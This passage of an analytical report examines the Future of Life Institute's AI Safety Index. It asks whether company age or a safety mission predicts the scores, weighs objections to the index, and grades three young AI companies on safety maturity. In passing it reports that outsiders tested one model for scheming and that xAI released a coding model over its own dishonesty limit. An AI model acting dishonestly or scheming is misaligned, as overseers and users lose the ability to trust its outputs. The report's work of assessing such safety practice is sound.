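| July 2026 | 9 | 0.53 |

The correlation between a company's age and its safety score disappeared and returned within a year, which should not happen if age has a real effect. In the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, xAI scored 1.23 and finished ahead of Meta, which is 19 years older. xAI was still fourth in December. By the following July, it had fallen to seventh, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth, and the institute had added Mistral, which came last. Leaving Mistral out lowers the latest correlation from 0.53 to 0.35.

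The founding dates are debatable too. Meta's date, 2004, is the year Facebook began, long before it did any AI research. Dating xAI the same way, from the founding of its owner, SpaceX, in 2002, lowers the correlation to 0.19. That date seems wrong for judging xAI's habits, but the drop shows how much the correlation depends on one company.

Across SaferAI's twelve companies, the correlation between age and score is about −0.01. Microsoft, founded in 1975, scores only two points more than xAI. This comparison may understate the weakness of young companies because it leaves out DeepSeek and Mistral, which have published no safety framework, although Mistral promised in 2024 to publish one.

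Age also overlaps with other explanations. Older companies tend to have more money and larger legal departments. DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all publish their models' weights, and all four are in the bottom five of the index. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a new comparison of how AI models behave as autonomous agents. Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of age from that of open weights.

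These scores are fairly encouraging for young companies. Being new may make it harder to do mature safety work, but the scores don't show that age makes much difference, and Anthropic ranked first when it was only five years old.

### Whether a safety mission explains Anthropic's place

Anthropic called itself a safety company from the beginning and has led the last three editions of the index, but a comparison of nine companies can't show that its mission explains its lead. If missions made no difference, any one company would still have a one-in-nine (11 percent) chance of coming first, so even a first-place finish by a single mission-driven company would fall short of the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance.

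Counting more companies as mission-driven doesn't help, because the result depends on which ones count.

| Companies counted as having a safety mission | Their places | Chance of doing at least this well if missions don't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 11% |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 1, 2 | 3% |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | 1, 2, 7 | 13% |

"At least this well" means that the places add up to the same number or less. Each version is defensible. OpenAI set out to benefit humanity, and Musk argued that a curious AI would be safe. Anyone who wanted a significant result could get one by leaving xAI out.

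Among the graded domains, Anthropic has its largest lead over OpenAI in governance, where it got a B and OpenAI a C. The two tie at D+ in existential safety, where Anthropic's mission should have made the biggest difference, because its founders worried most about AI that nobody could predict or steer. The experts credited both companies for their record of research on extreme risks but found that neither had an explicit strategy. Perhaps no company can earn a good grade in this domain yet, however sincere its mission.

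Anthropic may also benefit from having helped shape the scoring criteria. It published the first safety framework in September 2023, and both rankings now judge companies on their frameworks. One could call this an effect of Anthropic's mission, since a company that cares about safety is more likely to invent such a framework. It still gives Anthropic an advantage over a company with an equally good approach of a different kind.

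Anthropic's score also barely changed when the company weakened a central promise by dropping its unilateral pause commitments. It was 2.64 in July 2025 and 2.66 a year later, after the change. One expert said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic's framework still got the best grade, a B-. A score that changes so little after such a retreat is a poor measure of whether a company is keeping to its mission.

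A proper test would need many more companies, and someone would have to classify their missions before seeing their scores. By the standard calculation, reliably detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 companies. There aren't that many frontier AI companies, so better evidence will probably come from watching what individual companies do when following their mission requires them to give something up.

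### Objections to the index

The most serious objection is that companies gain points for disclosure. The institute accepts that it can't easily distinguish a company with poor practices from one that says little about good ones. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models from nine Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Only nine models had results published at or before launch. The companies may have tested the others privately.

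Limited disclosure explains some of the young companies' low scores, but probably not all. They also do badly on current harms, where grades depend more on benchmarks and incidents than on what a company chooses to reveal. xAI and Mistral both got an F there, and DeepSeek got a D-, the same as Meta. Keeping good tests secret is still a real shortcoming, because customers and governments have to rely on what they can check.

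The survey causes a related problem, because the five companies that answered it hold the top five places. This pattern is slightly less likely to arise by chance (one in 126) than the pattern with age. Answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. xAI had answered for every earlier edition, so not answering this time may have contributed to its fall. But a company with good practices also has more reason to answer. In xAI's case, the experts also had Grok's sexualized images to consider, and answering the survey would not have changed that.

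Letting experts choose their own weights makes the grades harder to reproduce. Someone who cares most about suicide and self-harm may grade a chatbot company quite differently from someone who worries about superintelligence. The defense is that nobody knows the correct weights, and a fixed formula would rely on the same judgment while making it harder to see. The top three companies have also stayed in the same order through the last three editions, though the panel changed little. The lower rankings have changed too much to justify the same confidence.

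The scores also reflect the views of their publisher, the Future of Life Institute, which says openly that it wants to create "reputational pressure". *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the institute's president blames weak regulation and competition for the poor grades. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company that rejects the institute's view of the danger is bound to lose points. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, for example, called the American safety debate a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and said Mistral wouldn't slow down, according to *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026).

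But Mensch's views can't explain much of Mistral's low score. The experts gave all six companies outside the top three an F for existential safety, so that domain hardly separates Mistral from Meta. The institute also publishes the evidence it gave the experts, so critics can regrade the companies.

A good grade doesn't show that a company is safe. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) points out that Anthropic, the top-ranked company, faces questions about whether its model played a part in a strike on an Iranian girls' school. Its chief executive said he didn't know how the military had used the model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the experts' concern about military work is a judgment about policy and doesn't show that such work makes a model unsafe.

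Finally, the index covers only three of the nine young companies introduced at the start. The institute mainly chose companies with highly capable released models, based on a public leaderboard from April 2026. That rules out SSI, which has released nothing, and Thinking Machines, which released its first model six weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence. There is no good reply to this objection, and anyone interested in the other six companies has to assess them from scratch.

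### Scoring three young companies

The five maturity levels are one way to do that. They run from improvised work (1) through repeatable (2), written down for the whole company (3) and measured (4) to systematically corrected (5). The table applies them to eight practices at Thinking Machines, xAI and SSI, using what was public in early December 2026. Each mark is the highest level the public evidence supports, and "unknown" means there is too little evidence for any mark. The table illustrates the method, and another careful reader could reach different marks.

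| Practice | Thinking Machines | xAI | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Unknown. Outsiders tested Inkling for scheming, which says little about the company's own research | Unknown. Musk has described tools for tracing deception, but there are no results to judge | Unknown. It has published no papers |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 2. It tested Inkling and Inkling-Small, including versions trained to comply | 2. It reuses tests on new models, but the topics covered vary | Unknown |
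| Thresholds | 1. It compared Inkling with existing open models and has yet to publish stop conditions | 2. It has a written framework, but the current one contains no numerical limits | Unknown. Its promise to keep safety "ahead" has no public measure |
| Power to stop a release | Unknown. It hasn't said who has this power | 1. The Future of Life Institute's experts found no defined decision-maker or oversight body | Unknown. Sutskever runs the research, and it isn't clear whether anyone can overrule him |
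| Outside testing | 2. Four organizations tested Inkling, and it planned outside checks before releasing Inkling 2 Small's weights | Unknown. SecureBio helped write test questions, which isn't the same as testing the model | Unknown. Nvidia saw its research but may not have examined safety |
| Safety staffing | Unknown. It has a team but gives no headcount | 1. Its AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025 | Unknown. It has about 50 employees and gives no breakdown |
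| Everyday product safety | 2. It has written rules for Inkling's behavior and tested the model in 17 languages | 1. Managers ignored repeated warnings before Grok produced sexualized images | Not applicable. It has no users |
| Public reporting | 2. It published cards for Inkling and Inkling-Small | 2. It now publishes cards regularly, though Grok 4's came six weeks late | 1. It has published almost nothing |

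No practice reaches the third level. Thinking Machines could reach it on thresholds by publishing its promised framework, if the document names the limits and the person who applies them. xAI already has a framework, so it may only need to add a few pages.

The fourth level requires a company to measure how good its tests are, for example by reporting how often two graders disagree. None of the three companies has published anything like that. xAI's revised honesty test looks like the kind of correction expected at the fifth level, but xAI would also have to show that the new version works better and recheck its earlier results.

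Several marks are easy to dispute:

- xAI's 2 for thresholds may be too generous, because it released a coding model that was over its own limit for dishonesty. It may also be too harsh, because xAI could have given European regulators measurable limits that it hasn't published.
- Thinking Machines has released only a few models, all since July. A skeptic could say that five months is too short to call anything repeatable and give it a 1 throughout.
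- xAI's 1 for staffing relies on evidence from 2025 and on the index's finding in July 2026. It began hiring more safety staff after the Grok scandal, so the mark may be out of date.
- SSI's 1 for reporting treats silence as evidence. That seems fair for this practice, since nobody can report to the public in secret, but SSI could answer that it has no model to report on.

Average marks can't establish which company is most mature, because too many marks are unknown. Thinking Machines averages 1.8 on the five practices with a mark, and xAI averages 1.5 on six. Each unknown mark could be anything from 1 to 5, so the true average over all eight practices could lie between 1.5 and 3.0 for Thinking Machines and between about 1.4 and 2.4 for xAI. These ranges overlap, so either company could have the higher average. SSI's average, over seven practices, could be anywhere from 1.0 to 4.4.

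Giving every criterion equal weight is also questionable. For Thinking Machines, which publishes its model weights, evaluations of modified models matter more than filters. At SSI, the quality of the alignment research, which is unknown, may matter more than everything else in the table combined.

The method can also penalize companies for being candid. Thinking Machines got a 1 for thresholds partly because it admitted that it hasn't settled what evidence should pause a release. SSI has said nothing about its thresholds and got an "unknown", which looks better. An investor can correct for this by treating every unknown about a safety procedure as a 1 until the company provides evidence. Unknowns about research methods deserve more patience, as discussed earlier for SSI.
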